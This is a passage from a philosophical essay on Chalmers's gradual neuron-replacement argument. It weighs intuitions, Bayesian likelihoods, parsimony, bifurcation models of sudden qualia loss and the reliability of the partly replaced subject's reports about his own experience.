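Brown has a good point about psychology, though. He imagines someone showing that whenever people judge one person to be bigger than another, the bigger person has more molecules. This wouldn't show that people judge size by counting molecules. Similarly, philosophers can reconstruct the replacement case as an argument, but this doesn't show that the argument is what persuades people. Many readers are probably convinced by the picture of a man chatting happily while the surgeon works, well before they reach the premise about self-knowledge. That explains how they came to believe the conclusion, but Norton can still insist that they are justified only if the argument is good.

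### Ordinary judgements about what would have happened

In *Armchair philosophy, metaphysical modality and counterfactual thinking*, Timothy Williamson (2005) offers a less exotic theory, that philosophers judge imaginary cases with the same ability people use for everyday conditionals about what would have happened. In a later summary, he gives the example of a light switch. You can know that if you had flicked the switch a moment ago, the light would have gone off, although you didn't. You imagine flicking it and then imagine what follows, guided by what you know about switches. Williamson stresses that this differs from fantasy because existing knowledge constrains it so tightly. People need this ability to learn from their mistakes, and philosophers apply it to stranger cases.

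Philosophy Etc's *Counterfactuals and intuitions* (2005) raises a difficulty. Whether such a conditional is true depends on what the actual world happens to be like. That seems to make it the wrong kind of evidence against claims about what something, such as knowledge, must be in any possible world, yet philosophers often use imaginary cases to refute such claims. The neuron replacement case mostly avoids this difficulty because Chalmers's conclusion is about the actual laws of nature. He would accept that the answer might have been different under different laws.

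A more serious problem is that people would imagine the patient as conscious whether or not silicon supports experience. The ability that Williamson describes is trustworthy about light switches because people have flicked thousands of them and seen what happened. They have also had plenty of practice predicting what other people will say and do, so they can easily and correctly imagine that the patient keeps praising the uniforms. But they judge what another person is experiencing mostly by what that person says and does, and the story stipulates that the patient talks and acts normally.

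People also tend to assume that small changes don't matter. Someone in London who takes one step is still in London. People need this assumption, and it is nearly always right, but applying it many times in a row leads to error, because enough steps will take anyone out of London. Losing one neuron obviously doesn't end a person's consciousness, and a reader might repeat that thought a hundred billion times to conclude that replacing every neuron wouldn't end it either. Chalmers doesn't argue this way, since he allows that experience might fade a little at every step and argues against the fading on other grounds. But a reader who feels that the patient must still be conscious may be relying on the assumption about small changes rather than on Chalmers's argument.

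### Should intuitions count at all?

Many philosophers would say that a strong intuition about the patient is itself a reason to believe it. Michael Huemer defends a general principle like this, called phenomenal conservatism. If something seems true to you, and you have no reason to doubt the appearance, the appearance gives you at least some justification for believing it. So if it seems to you that nobody could be as wrong about his own experience as Joe, you have some justification for thinking so, even if you haven't first proved that your intuitions are reliable.

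It is sensible to start by trusting how things seem, since anyone who distrusted every appearance until it was proved reliable could never begin. But this gives just as much initial support to someone who finds it obvious that a box of chips feels nothing. It also justifies an intuition only while there is no reason to doubt it. There are at least two reasons to doubt the intuition that consciousness survives neuron replacement. Intelligent people have the opposite intuition, and ordinary habits would produce this one even if it were false.

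Robert Cummins wants philosophers to test their intuitions independently before relying on them. He compares intuitions with Galileo's telescope, which showed mountains on the moon. Critics could reasonably wonder whether the telescope had created them, but Galileo could test it on distant objects on Earth and then check those objects directly. Judgements about consciousness can partly be tested in a similar way. A doctor who thinks that a patient was awake during an operation can ask her afterwards what she remembers. But all such checks involve creatures with neurons, and they rely on reports, which by stipulation don't change in the replacement case. Nobody has an independent way to check intuitions about isomorphs, and Cummins adds that if philosophers did have one, they would hardly need the intuitions.

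His standard may be too strict, since people can't check their most basic ways of forming beliefs, such as memory, without using them. But memories mostly agree with one another and lead to successful predictions, while intuitions about functional isomorphs do neither.

Edouard Machery argues that people's judgements become unreliable in unusual cases that separate features which normally go together, because people learned to make those judgements where the features coincided. Neuron replacement is such a case. In every known conscious creature, the organization comes with living cells, and the scenario is designed to separate the two.

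Daniel Dennett introduced the term "intuition pump" in his 1980 commentary on Searle's Chinese room. An intuition pump is a story that produces a conviction by drawing attention to some details and away from others. Dennett doesn't think such stories are worthless, and he uses many himself, but he recommends varying the details to see whether the conviction survives. In Chalmers's story, the chips are tiny, tidy and hidden in the skull. If homunculi passing notes replace them, many people are no longer confident that anyone is having experiences, although the organization is the same. Their original confidence therefore depended partly on details that are irrelevant if organizational invariance is true. The premises about Joe apply equally to chips and homunculi, so they survive this test better than the bare intuition that the patient is fine.

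### The record in a neighboring debate

Philosophers who study personal identity have relied on imagined cases for more than three centuries, since John Locke described a prince's soul entering the body of a cobbler. Some think that a person is a living organism, and others that someone remains the same person through the continuity of memories or other mental features. In Derek Parfit's example, a machine on Earth records the state of every cell in a traveler's body and destroys the body, and another machine builds an exact duplicate on Mars. Some people think the traveler has arrived, while others think he is dead. Each side finds its own verdict natural, and the two sides have mostly disagreed about new cases as well.

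One diagnosis is that these cases are badly designed experiments. In a good experiment, researchers change one factor at a time, get the same result when they repeat the procedure, and measure what they think they are measuring. Parfit's machine changes far more than the traveler's location. If its owners can store the recording for a hundred years before building the duplicate, people can travel into the future, and parents can meet children older than themselves. People who lived with such machines might think about death quite differently, so it is hard to know what causes an intuition about the traveler.

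Neuron replacement is better designed in one respect, because only the material changes. But people who imagine it reach different conclusions, as Moravec and Searle did. Their judgments may also show only how readily people attribute experience to someone who talks like a human being, rather than whether experience survives the replacement.

### What professional philosophers think

*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, collected the views of 1785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists one of these as "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation)", with the answers "survival" and "death". A little over half of the respondents accepted or leaned towards "death", and a little over a quarter accepted or leaned towards "survival". When asked which groups include conscious members, about two in five included future AI systems.

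Neither question is exactly about whether the patient stays conscious. The uploading question is about survival, and it doesn't specify how the emulation replaces the brain. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), Chalmers describes both gradual replacement and scanning, and many people's verdicts depend on which method is used. On the question about future AI systems, a philosopher might expect them to be conscious because of some organization quite unlike a brain's, or doubt it only because she expects them to have the wrong organization.

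Views about the nature of the mind don't settle the matter either. Conscience and Consciousness' *Materialism Remains the Majority View…But Only Just!* (2021) reports that 51.9 percent of respondents accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind and 32.1 percent towards non-physicalism. About three quarters of the non-physicalists were dualists, who think the mental is something beyond the physical, and about a quarter were panpsychists, who think experience is a basic and widespread feature of nature. But a physicalist can think consciousness is a biological process that silicon can't support, and a dualist can accept organizational invariance as a law.

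Philosophers who thought people survive teletransportation and uploading also tended to think that future AI systems will be conscious and that there is understanding in the Chinese room. But SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021) notes that these correlations were weak. So philosophers don't seem to judge all these cases by a single view about whether material matters.

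Because of this disagreement, nobody can defend a premise about such cases by saying that everyone finds it obvious. Anyone who has no reason to think their own judgement is better than that of the people who disagree should also be less confident in it. But the disagreement doesn't show that any particular intuition is wrong. A survey can't identify which premise of an argument is false, and the respondents didn't say which one they would reject.

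### Chalmers's own distrust of intuition

Chalmers calls intuition "unreliable as a guide to empirical possibility", and for this reason sets aside the feeling that the population of China couldn't have experiences. But he rejects suddenly disappearing qualia as implausible "if not entirely bizarre", and he also uses "bizarre" to describe how a group mind strikes Block. He rejects Joe as very implausible too. Joe is about as remote from anything anyone has encountered as Block's population is, so Chalmers seems to trust intuitions about remote cases only when they agree with his view.

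Chalmers's best defense is that he relies on a different kind of judgement. People who deny that the population has experiences are judging directly which physical systems have them, and such judgements have a known failure, since they would have ruled out neurons too. Chalmers's judgement about Joe applies a generalization about how experience and belief go together in rational beings, which has a lot of evidence behind it and no clear counterexample. His judgement about sudden disappearance applies a generalization about known laws. He is also only comparing the drawbacks of each view, not claiming a proof.

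This defense works fairly well, because a judgement backed by a general, well-supported reason deserves more weight than one without. But the argument still relies partly on intuition. The evidence for Chalmers's generalization comes from ordinary brains, and nobody has data on whether it holds for mixed brains, so someone still has to judge how plausible that is. Block could also say that his intuition rests on a generalization, since every known conscious being has been an animal. Chalmers needs a reason to extend his own generalization beyond neurons while refusing to extend Block's beyond animals.

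### What exactly is the evidence?

A little probability theory makes it easier to see what an imagined replacement could contribute. Let $I$ be substrate independence, let $D$ be substrate dependence, and let $E$ be some piece of evidence. Bayes' rule in odds form is

$$\frac{P(I \mid E)}{P(D \mid E)} = \frac{P(I)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(E \mid I)}{P(E \mid D)}.$$

Learning $E$ multiplies the odds of independence over dependence by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of $E$ if independence is true divided by its probability if dependence is true. If the odds were even and $E$ is twice as probable on independence, the odds become two to one, and the probability of independence rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the ratio is 1, $E$ leaves the odds unchanged.

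The most obvious candidate for $E$ is the patient's report that he still sees bright red. He gives this report whichever hypothesis is true, so both probabilities and their ratio are 1. The same holds for the report Chalmers would give in the dancing qualia experiment, even though he thinks that report would be hard to dispute. Such a report would be good evidence that the chips work as neurons do, which real experiments could test, but it isn't evidence about whether working chips support experience.

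Another candidate is the real observation that many people find the case compelling. It would favor independence if people were more likely to find the case compelling when independence is true. For illustration, if that probability is 0.8 under independence and 0.7 under dependence, the likelihood ratio is 8/7, which raises an even chance of independence to only 0.53. A much higher ratio is hard to justify, because the habits of judging consciousness by behavior and ignoring small changes would make the case compelling on either hypothesis, and there is no known way for the true laws of consciousness to influence people's intuitions about silicon. The number of people who agree adds little, since people who share these habits would tend to reach the same judgment whether or not it is true.

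The remaining candidate is the discovery that substrate dependence has a consequence that is hard to accept, such as a case like Joe's. This discovery is the replacement case's main contribution, but it only works out what substrate dependence already implied and adds no new data about the world.

Suppose a detective thinks there is an even chance that a member of the household committed a murder. She then realizes that only the cook and the gardener were at home, and that she would give each of them a probability of no more than 0.1. The probability that one of the two did it can't be more than 0.2, so her original probabilities, or *priors*, were incoherent. She has to change at least one of them, even though she hasn't found a clue.

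### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts with a probability of 0.5 for independence and 0.5 for dependence. For simplicity, dependence here means that a silicon isomorph has no experience at all, which leaves out inverted qualia. She then considers what could happen during the replacement if dependence were true. She gives 0.02 to a sudden loss of experience, 0.05 to a fading that the subject doesn't notice, and 0.13 to the possibility that it is indeterminate whether the systems in the middle have experience. These add up to 0.20, which is less than the 0.5 she initially gave dependence.

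If she keeps independence at 0.5, her probabilities now add up to 0.70. They have to add up to 1, so she divides each of them by 0.70, which is called renormalizing. If $x$ is the number she gives to indeterminate middle cases, the new probability of independence is

$$P(I) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.02 + 0.05 + x}.$$

| Number given to indeterminate middle cases | Total for dependence before renormalizing | Probability of independence afterwards |
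|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | about 0.88 |
| 0.13 | 0.20 | about 0.71 |
| 0.35 | 0.42 | about 0.54 |

So even if she finds sudden loss and unnoticed fading almost incredible, her confidence may barely change if she takes indeterminate cases seriously. Someone who never considers them will end up far more confident.

She could also restore coherence by keeping her probability for dependence at 0.5 and multiplying the numbers for the three possibilities by 2.5, which gives 0.05, 0.125 and 0.325. An opponent of Chalmers does this when she accepts that beings like Joe are more probable than they first seemed. Which correction is reasonable depends on whether she is surer of her original view of dependence or of her judgements about its consequences.

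The example is also one-sided, because she has examined only the consequences of dependence. Independence has strange consequences too, including that the population of China would be conscious as a whole if it were organized to work like a brain. If thinking about these consequences lowered her probability for independence from 0.5 to 0.2 before renormalizing, the two hypotheses would be equally probable again.

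She also has to avoid counting the same consideration twice. After the correction in the middle row of the table, the odds in favor of independence are 0.5 to 0.2, or 2.5 to 1. If she then treated the implausible consequences of dependence as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.5, the odds would become 6.25 to 1 and the probability of independence about 0.86, even though she had learned nothing new. She could make a similar mistake with the fading and dancing arguments, since both depend on the principle that rational people can tell what their experiences are like. Anyone who doubts that principle should doubt both arguments, so they don't count as two independent reasons.

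Double counting can also begin with the starting probability. Someone may give independence a high starting probability because it makes the laws of consciousness simpler, and then give sudden loss a very low probability because it would make those laws more complicated. If her starting probability already accounted for that complication, she has counted it against dependence twice.

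## Parsimony and the case against a sudden loss of consciousness

Chalmers has two easily confused reasons for rejecting suddenly disappearing qualia. A sudden loss would require a discontinuity in the laws of nature, and any particular point for it, such as the replacement of 25 or 50 percent of the neurons, would be arbitrary.

### Jumps and arbitrary thresholds

A law can have an arbitrary threshold or a sudden jump without having both. Suppose the vividness of experience fell smoothly as chips replaced neurons, and reached zero when exactly 37 percent of the neurons were gone. Nothing abrupt would happen, but people would still want to know why the number was 37. Now suppose instead that a brain supports experience only if every part of it is living tissue. That threshold is principled, but the very first chip would end all experience. This is hard to believe, partly because people lose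 neurons throughout their lives and stay conscious, and a working chip should hardly do more harm than a missing neuron.

The case against a sudden loss of consciousness is an induction from physics. Chalmers observes that in all known fundamental laws, one magnitude depends continuously on another, so a small enough change in the cause makes only a small change in the effect. The surgeon could also replace a single neuron piece by piece, so a sudden loss would have to result from replacing a few molecules.

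A nuclear chain reaction is an apparent counterexample. It dies out in a bare sphere of uranium-235 that weighs less than about fifty kilograms, but grows in a slightly heavier one. However, the rate at which neutrons multiply rises smoothly with the mass, and the large difference in outcome comes from compounding that rate over many generations. Chalmers discusses cases of this kind in a footnote. He argues that because the underlying dependence is continuous, there are always intermediate cases with intermediate values, and that intermediate values of experience would just be fading qualia.

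The induction is reasonable, but it covers only physical laws, and a law linking matter to experience would be of a different sort. The induction is also much weaker against someone who thinks that a headache simply is a kind of brain activity, because she doesn't need a fundamental law to connect the two. On her view, losing the headache is more like bricks ceasing to form a wall, which doesn't require a fundamental law about walls.

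Mogensen gives an analogy for how a sudden loss could happen without a strange law. He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over down a page, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no sentence at all. The writing gets fainter, but every legible sentence describes equally bright socks. Perhaps, as a brain turns into silicon, the physical state that carries the experience similarly degrades, while the experience continues to represent bright uniforms until nothing is left to represent them.

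This would also explain why the subject notices nothing. People who try to attend to their experience of a blue sky mostly end up attending to the blue of the sky. If what the experience represents stays the same, the subject has little to get wrong. The analogy helps less if, as Chalmers holds, a basic law links experience to matter, because that law would still have to assign fully vivid experience to a badly degraded state and none to a slightly worse one.

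The complaint about arbitrariness is weaker than the complaint about jumps. Any specific threshold is improbable, but it doesn't follow that there is probably no threshold. If there are a hundred equally likely places for one, each gets only a hundredth of the probability that a threshold exists, but together they account for all of it. Chalmers can reply that nothing guarantees there is a threshold, and that laws without unexplained numbers are more likely in the first place. But physics contains many unexplained numbers, such as the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, which is about 1836. Other numbers looked arbitrary until someone derived them, as physicists can now derive the fifty kilograms from facts about neutrons.

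### A collapse that follows from a smooth equation

Sebastián and Martínez (2024) argue in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia* that experience may collapse suddenly even under a continuous law. They think Chalmers is caught in a "gradualist trap", the assumption that only an abrupt change in underlying conditions can produce an abrupt change in what depends on them. The state a changing system settles into is usually what matters about it, and a tiny change in conditions can eliminate that state. Mathematicians call this a *bifurcation*.

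Their example, as Mogensen reports it, is the equation

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = LH + H^3 - H^5,$$

where $H$ is the vividness of experience and $L$ corresponds to the number of active neurons. Since the interesting values of $L$ are negative, it makes sense to read it as a rescaled count that goes down as chips replace neurons. Vividness stays constant where the right-hand side is zero, which happens at $H = 0$ and where

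$$H^2 = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1+4L}}{2}.$$

The plus sign gives a vivid state to which $H$ returns after a small disturbance. The minus sign gives a threshold above which vividness climbs back to the vivid state and below which it falls towards zero.

| $L$ | Vivid state | Watershed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| −0.10 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| −0.20 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| −0.24 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| −0.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
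| −0.26 | none | none |

The vivid state and the watershed meet at $L = -0.25$. Below that value the square root has no real value and only $H = 0$ remains, so one more tiny replacement ends the experience of a subject whose vividness had settled at 0.71.

Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think vividness obeys an equation like this. He also points out that $H$ still passes through every value between 0.71 and zero, and that the equation doesn't determine whether it does so quickly in any ordinary sense. Only the stability of certain values of $H$ changes discontinuously, and stability isn't the kind of magnitude Chalmers was discussing. It also can't be that experience exists only while $H$ is stable, because any vividness above zero implies some experience.

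Both sides are partly right about continuity. At any time after the operation, vividness is a continuous function of $L$, as Chalmers would expect. Only its long-run value jumps from 0.71 to zero. A sequence of continuous functions can have a discontinuous limit, so Chalmers's remark that "there is no way to compound continuity into discontinuity" is true at any finite time but false in the limit.

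Whether the subject would resemble Joe depends on how fast the collapse is. If $L$ is below the threshold by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the equation implies that vividness stays near 0.71 for about $\pi/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ units of time. Suppose that replacing all $10^{11}$ neurons lowers $L$ by 1. If the surgeon stops one neuron past the threshold, $\varepsilon$ is at most $10^{-11}$, so vividness stays near 0.71 for about a million units or more. It then falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in about ten units. If a unit is a millisecond, vividness barely changes for a quarter of an hour or more, and then most of the remaining experience disappears in about a hundredth of a second, which is too short for the subject to form a considered belief about it. If a unit is a minute, he spends about ten minutes calling the uniforms bright while he barely experiences their color. Random disturbances would shorten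 the wait before the fall. The equation alone doesn't determine which case is correct, because it doesn't set the length of a unit.

Some fading also happens before the collapse. If an intact brain has $L = 0$, vividness drops from 1 to 0.71 while the subject's reports stay the same. A surgeon who stopped at $L = -0.24$ would leave the subject permanently at 0.77. The subject would then be wrong about his experience, though much less wrong than Joe.

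The equation explains the location of the threshold only by introducing other unexplained numbers. If the terms $H^3$ and $H^5$ have coefficients $a$ and $b$ instead of 1, the threshold is at $L = -a^2/4b$, and nobody knows how to measure $a$ or $b$. So the model avoids a discontinuity in the law by making the law more complicated.

Bifurcations may well be important in real brains. Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, propose one to explain the brain activity that occurs when information becomes consciously available. But this doesn't make a collapse during neuron replacement more likely, because chips that do the work of neurons would reproduce any bifurcation in the pattern of firing. Sebastián and Martínez's argument requires vividness to collapse while the firing continues as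 before, and that would take an additional process that the firing doesn't reflect.

### Why simplicity might be a guide to truth

An unexplained threshold or a complicated equation counts against a theory only if simpler theories are more likely to be true. Scientists and philosophers widely think we should prefer simpler theories, other things being equal, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science*. But they may prefer them only because they are easier to understand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attempts to justify the preference have ranged from theology in the early modern period to modern results in probability theory and statistics.

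Under Bayes' rule, simplicity can affect a theory's probability only through the theory's prior probability or through how probable the theory makes the evidence. If two theories are equal in both respects, they are equally probable, even if one is much simpler. William Roche, in *The Perils of Parsimony*, rejects the thesis that the more parsimonious of two otherwise equal theories is always the more probable. Anyone who appeals to simplicity therefore has to explain how it raises either the prior or the probability of the evidence.

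One candidate law, the *functional law*, is that organization F is sufficient for experience, whatever the system is made of. Another, the *tissue law*, is that F is sufficient in living tissue but not without it. The two laws are rivals only because the tissue law includes this restriction. The functional law already implies that F in living tissue is sufficient, so that claim alone can't be less probable than the functional law.

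The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes the razor of silence, a rule against asserting that something exists without evidence, from the razor of denial, which goes further and denies that it exists. The razor of silence leaves open whether silicon neurons would preserve consciousness, because consciousness might still depend on an extra condition that silicon doesn't meet. Parsimony supports the functional law only if it justifies denying that any such condition exists.

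### Shorter laws

One way to give simpler theories higher priors is to write every theory as a string of zeros and ones and to halve its prior for each additional digit:

$$P(T) \propto 2^{-\ell(T)},$$

where $\ell(T)$ is the length of theory $T$. Suppose that "and it must be living tissue" takes ten digits. Then the tissue law starts out about a thousand times less probable than the functional law.

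Half of Joe's brain is living tissue, so the tissue law is incomplete until someone specifies how much tissue is enough. If the answer is a whole percentage, picking it out from a hundred possibilities takes nearly seven more binary digits, which divides the prior by about a hundred. As with the lottery tickets, this penalty for arbitrariness applies to each particular threshold but not to the claim that there is one. The functional law is also incomplete until someone specifies the grain at which organization matters and how closely a slightly faulty chip must match its neuron.

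The main problem with this method is that a law's length depends on the language used to state it. Suppose a community has a short word, "brainwork", for organization F in living tissue, and no word for F itself. Its members can state the tissue law in a few words, but to state the functional law they need the longer phrase "brainwork, or anything like brainwork except in its material". Mathematicians have proved that the shortest descriptions of the same thing in any two general-purpose languages differ in length by no more than a fixed amount, so the choice of language is unimportant for very long descriptions. But the two laws differ by only a few words, and the fixed amount could easily be larger.

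There is a more general reason to expect complicated theories to have low priors. Since there are infinitely many possible theories and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, nearly all of them must have very low probabilities. Only finitely many theories are shorter than any given length, so most of the improbable ones are long. However, we can't infer from this which of two particular theories is more probable.

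### Sharper predictions

Simpler theories sometimes do better because they make more specific predictions. In Copernicus's system, Venus orbits closer to the Sun than the Earth does, so it can never appear far from the Sun in the sky. Ptolemy's system could have placed Venus anywhere, and astronomers had to set its motion to match their observation that it stays near the Sun. That observation was therefore more probable on Copernicus's theory, which is a reason to believe the theory that doesn't depend on a taste for simplicity.

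Sober thinks that many good appeals to parsimony work this way. In a review of Sober's book *Ockham's Razors*, Velasco (2018) distinguishes two patterns in these appeals. The first is justified when the simpler theory also makes the evidence more probable. The second concerns prediction from noisy data, where a model with many adjustable parameters tends to fit the noise and so predicts new data less accurately.

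Neither pattern helps us choose between the functional law and the tissue law. Every being that people know to be conscious has both the right organization and living tissue. Both laws imply that such a being is conscious, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The functional law also makes a prediction about silicon, but nobody has an uncontroversial way to check it. And there are no measurements of experience in silicon, so the tissue law's condition about living tissue can't be the result of overfitting noisy ones.

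### What background knowledge supports

Sober also argues that whether simplicity is a guide to truth depends on what else one knows about the subject. If two students hand in identical essays, their teacher concludes that both came from one source, which is a simpler explanation than each student composing the same sentences independently. Her conclusion is justified because she knows that two people rarely write the same essay by chance. If she had asked them to write out a poem from memory, identical pages would be no reason to suspect cheating.

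Without background knowledge of this kind, people can use the razor to support almost anything. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that psychologists have used it both against and for the hypothesis that chimpanzees understand what others are thinking. One researcher might count the kinds of mental state attributed to the chimpanzee, while another might count the separate habits needed to explain its behavior without those states.

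The relevant background knowledge is about which properties depend on material. The ability to add numbers doesn't, since people can do it with brains, beads or transistors. Many natural properties do. A steel rod can be a strong magnet, but a wooden rod of the same shape can't. Mogensen suggests that consciousness could resemble water, which is the liquid phase of H<sub>2</sub>O. Another clear, drinkable liquid with similar molecules wouldn't be water. In another of his examples, admirers of a statue of Aristotle replace its bronze with gold, bit by bit. The shape never changes, but by the end no bronze is left.

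A defender of the functional law can object that none of these cases shows what the tissue law requires, which is that a change of material can remove a significant property while leaving all the relevant behavior intact. The wooden rod fails to attract iron, so its material makes a difference to what it does. The golden statue does everything relevant that the bronze one did, but it seems to lack only a name, whereas a patient who no longer feels anything has lost something that matters. Cases that meet the requirement are hard to find.

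There are no known cases in which a change of material removed a property without changing any behavior. This favors the functional law, but only modestly, because scientists detect the absence of a property through differences in behavior and so would probably have missed such a case.

In *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, Huemer (2009) doubts that parsimony has any evidential value in typical philosophical debates. He considers four accounts of why it is a virtue in science and finds that none extends naturally to physicalism, which avoids nonphysical minds, or to nominalism, which avoids abstract objects such as numbers.

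Huemer criticizes the preference for theories with fewer kinds of things. Supporters of the functional law and the tissue law accept the same kinds of things (organization, living tissue and experience) and disagree only about the conditions for experience. Claims about laws of nature are also closer to ordinary science than claims about whether numbers exist. But Huemer's test for parsimony arguments still applies. The simplicity of Copernicus's theory mattered because there were observations of Venus, and there are no comparable observations for silicon.

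### Identities instead of laws

Some opponents of substrate independence identify experience with brain activity rather than proposing a law that links the two. In 1959 J. J. C. Smart argued that sensations are brain processes, as lightning is an electrical discharge. Polger's *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?* describes how Smart used this identity theory to defend a thoroughly physical view of the mind when behaviorism was still dominant. If experience is identical to a certain kind of brain activity, a silicon isomorph lacks experience because it lacks that activity, and no law needs a separate condition about living tissue.

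A functionalist can propose an identity as well, between experience and an organization. This gives four theories to compare.

| Theory | Distinct properties | Linking laws | What has to be present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional law | organization and experience | one | F |
| Tissue law | organization, material and experience | one | F and living tissue |
| Functional identity | organization | none | F |
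| Biological identity | brain activity | none | a certain kind of brain activity |

If we count distinct properties and linking laws, the two identities are equally simple, and both are simpler than the functional law. This is awkward for Chalmers, because his nonreductive functionalism needs a linking law. If we count conditions instead, the theories that require only F seem simpler, but only if we describe "a certain kind of brain activity" as two conditions, F plus living tissue. A neuroscientist who had discovered the relevant activity might have a single name for it, and would see no more reason to divide it into organization and material than a chemist sees to divide water into liquidity and H<sub>2</sub>O.

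Philosophers often defend identity theory as the best explanation of why mental states and brain states go together. *Identités psychophysiques et inférence à la meilleure explication* (Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig, 2013) argues that this kind of inference can't support the theory. Even if it can, we can't tell from the correlations whether consciousness is identical to the brain's organization or to its activity, because the two have occurred together in every brain anyone has studied.

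### Is carbon-based consciousness evidence?

Some defenders of substrate independence argue that the existence of conscious carbon-based creatures is evidence for it. If consciousness depended on a particular material, they say, that material could have been carbon, silicon, aluminium or something else, so it would be surprising if carbon worked. If material doesn't matter, carbon was bound to work. With ten equally likely materials, the likelihood ratio is 10, which raises the probability of independence from 0.5 to about 0.91.

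The number ten is hard to defend. Even if consciousness doesn't depend on its material, a material works only if it can carry the right organization, and nobody can make anything organized like a brain out of helium. Only materials that can carry that organization are relevant, and there may be very few of them. Substrate dependence also allows more than one material to work. If $q$ is the probability, given dependence, that carbon is among the materials that work, the likelihood ratio is $1/q$. Someone who expects consciousness to need the complex, self-maintaining chemistry that carbon makes possible might set $q$ at 0.8. The ratio is then 1.25, which raises an even chance of independence only to 0.56.

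There is also a selection effect. Suppose the first person to find a lodestone, a naturally magnetic rock, picked it up because it attracted iron. He would be wrong to reason that if magnetism depended on material, it would be surprising for this rock to be magnetic, so any rock would probably be magnetic. Because he chose the rock for its magnetism, it would be magnetic however rare such rocks were.

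Conscious beings who wonder about their own material are in a similar position. Their material must be able to support consciousness, or they couldn't wonder about it. This is true whether or not consciousness requires a particular material, so observers' finding that their own material is suitable has a likelihood ratio of 1. Knowing that the material is carbon adds little evidence, because if carbon is the easiest material from which to evolve a complicated animal, most naturally evolved observers will be made of it on either hypothesis. Pober and Schwitzgebel's Copernican argument avoids this problem by appealing to alien creatures with other chemistries.

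Philosophers disagree, however, about whether a selection effect always removes the evidence. Suppose fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. He could not have observed any other outcome, but he is surely right to suspect that they meant to miss. Similarly, someone might treat the existence of conscious observers as a fact that needs explaining, and prefer independence because it makes their existence more likely. The likelihood ratio is then $1/q$ again. To estimate $q$, she would have to judge how promising carbon was as a material for consciousness while setting aside the fact that she is herself conscious and carbon-based.

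## Whether the subject's reports can be trusted

Simplicity gives substrate independence only modest support, so the argument depends mostly on the premise about Joe, the subject halfway through the replacement. Chalmers claims that a conscious, rational person who is paying attention couldn't be massively wrong about his own experience. If so, anyone who grants that Joe is conscious should also believe him when he says the uniforms look bright red. Critics reply that Joe's reports would be worthless as evidence in exactly the circumstances Chalmers describes.

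### The regularity behind the premise

Chalmers offers the premise as an empirical generalization from familiar cases. It covers only beings with the relevant concepts, so a newborn who feels pain but can't think "I am in pain" doesn't contradict it. If Joe could exist, experience and thought would be much more loosely connected than they seem to be in ordinary life.

People make large mistakes about their experience. Many believe that they see the whole scene in sharp color. But if someone stares straight ahead and slowly brings in a playing card from the side, she can't tell whether it is red or black until it is surprisingly close to the center of her view. People also disagree about whether they feel their shoes all day or only when they think about them. Unless their experiences differ enormously, one group is badly wrong about how much they feel from moment to moment. In experiments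 on change blindness, people miss large changes in a picture, and some keep talking to a stranger without noticing that a different person has taken the stranger's place.

These mistakes support the possibility of someone like Joe less than one might expect. People mostly make them about things they aren't attending to, and can discover them, as the woman with the card does. Joe, however, is attending to a mild twinge when he takes it for a throbbing headache, and nothing he could do would correct the mistake. Chalmers claims only that rational subjects are capable of reasonable judgements about their experience, and someone who overlooks something she could have noticed is still capable of them.

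In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, Block (2023) distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to have an experience, from access consciousness, which is cognitive access to that experience. He argues that phenomenal consciousness can occur without access. This would mean that people have experiences they can't report, which is the reverse of Joe's case, since he reports experiences he doesn't have.

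It is harder to say how anyone established the regularity. Nobody can measure another person's experience and compare it with her reports, so researchers check whether her reports fit her abilities, for example whether someone who claims to see many shades can sort them. Such checks show that people's judgements match the processing that accompanies experience in ordinary brains. They show that the judgements match the experience itself only if the processing and the experience go together. Joe would pass every check, since he sorts shades as well as anyone. Each person can also consider her own case, where her experience seems to match her judgements, but she is then relying on the same faculty she is trying to check.

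### Searle's patient

Searle imagines a patient who knows he is going blind while his voice reports seeing a red object. This patient judges his own experience correctly, so he is not a counterexample to Chalmers's premise. But if such a patient could exist, an opponent could accept the premise and still deny that silicon supports experience.

Chalmers replies that new beliefs cannot form if the organization is unchanged, and he stresses how large the change of belief would have to be. He is willing to imagine, for the sake of argument, that a change of material could turn a few experiences from red to blue. But Searle's patient goes from enjoying a basketball game to thinking, in Chalmers's words, "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" If thoughts depend on the brain at all, the rule connecting them would have to match the same organization with one train of thought in neurons and a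 completely different one in silicon. Searle also mentions that the patient might slowly become paralyzed. Chalmers sets this possibility aside because paralysis would show that the chips had failed to copy the organization.

Few of Chalmers's opponents believe that the mind works like this, so they do better to accept that Joe is mistaken and explain why his mistake would be unsurprising.

### Blindness denial

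Some real people seem to be as wrong about their experience as Joe is. In Anton syndrome, which usually follows damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain, a patient is blind but denies it. He may confidently describe his doctor's clothes, and blame the lighting when he walks into a chair.

Chalmers sets aside blindness denial because these patients' ways of forming beliefs are impaired. He says someone in that condition might just as well believe they are Napoleon. Joe, by contrast, is thoughtful and sensible, draws no strange inferences and doesn't invent stories.

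The cases do differ, because the blind patient ignores plenty of evidence that he can't see, while Joe never gets a color wrong or bumps into anything. It is also unclear how much the syndrome involves errors about experience. Some patients may have vivid mental images and mistake them for sight, in which case they would be right that they have visual experiences and wrong only about their source.

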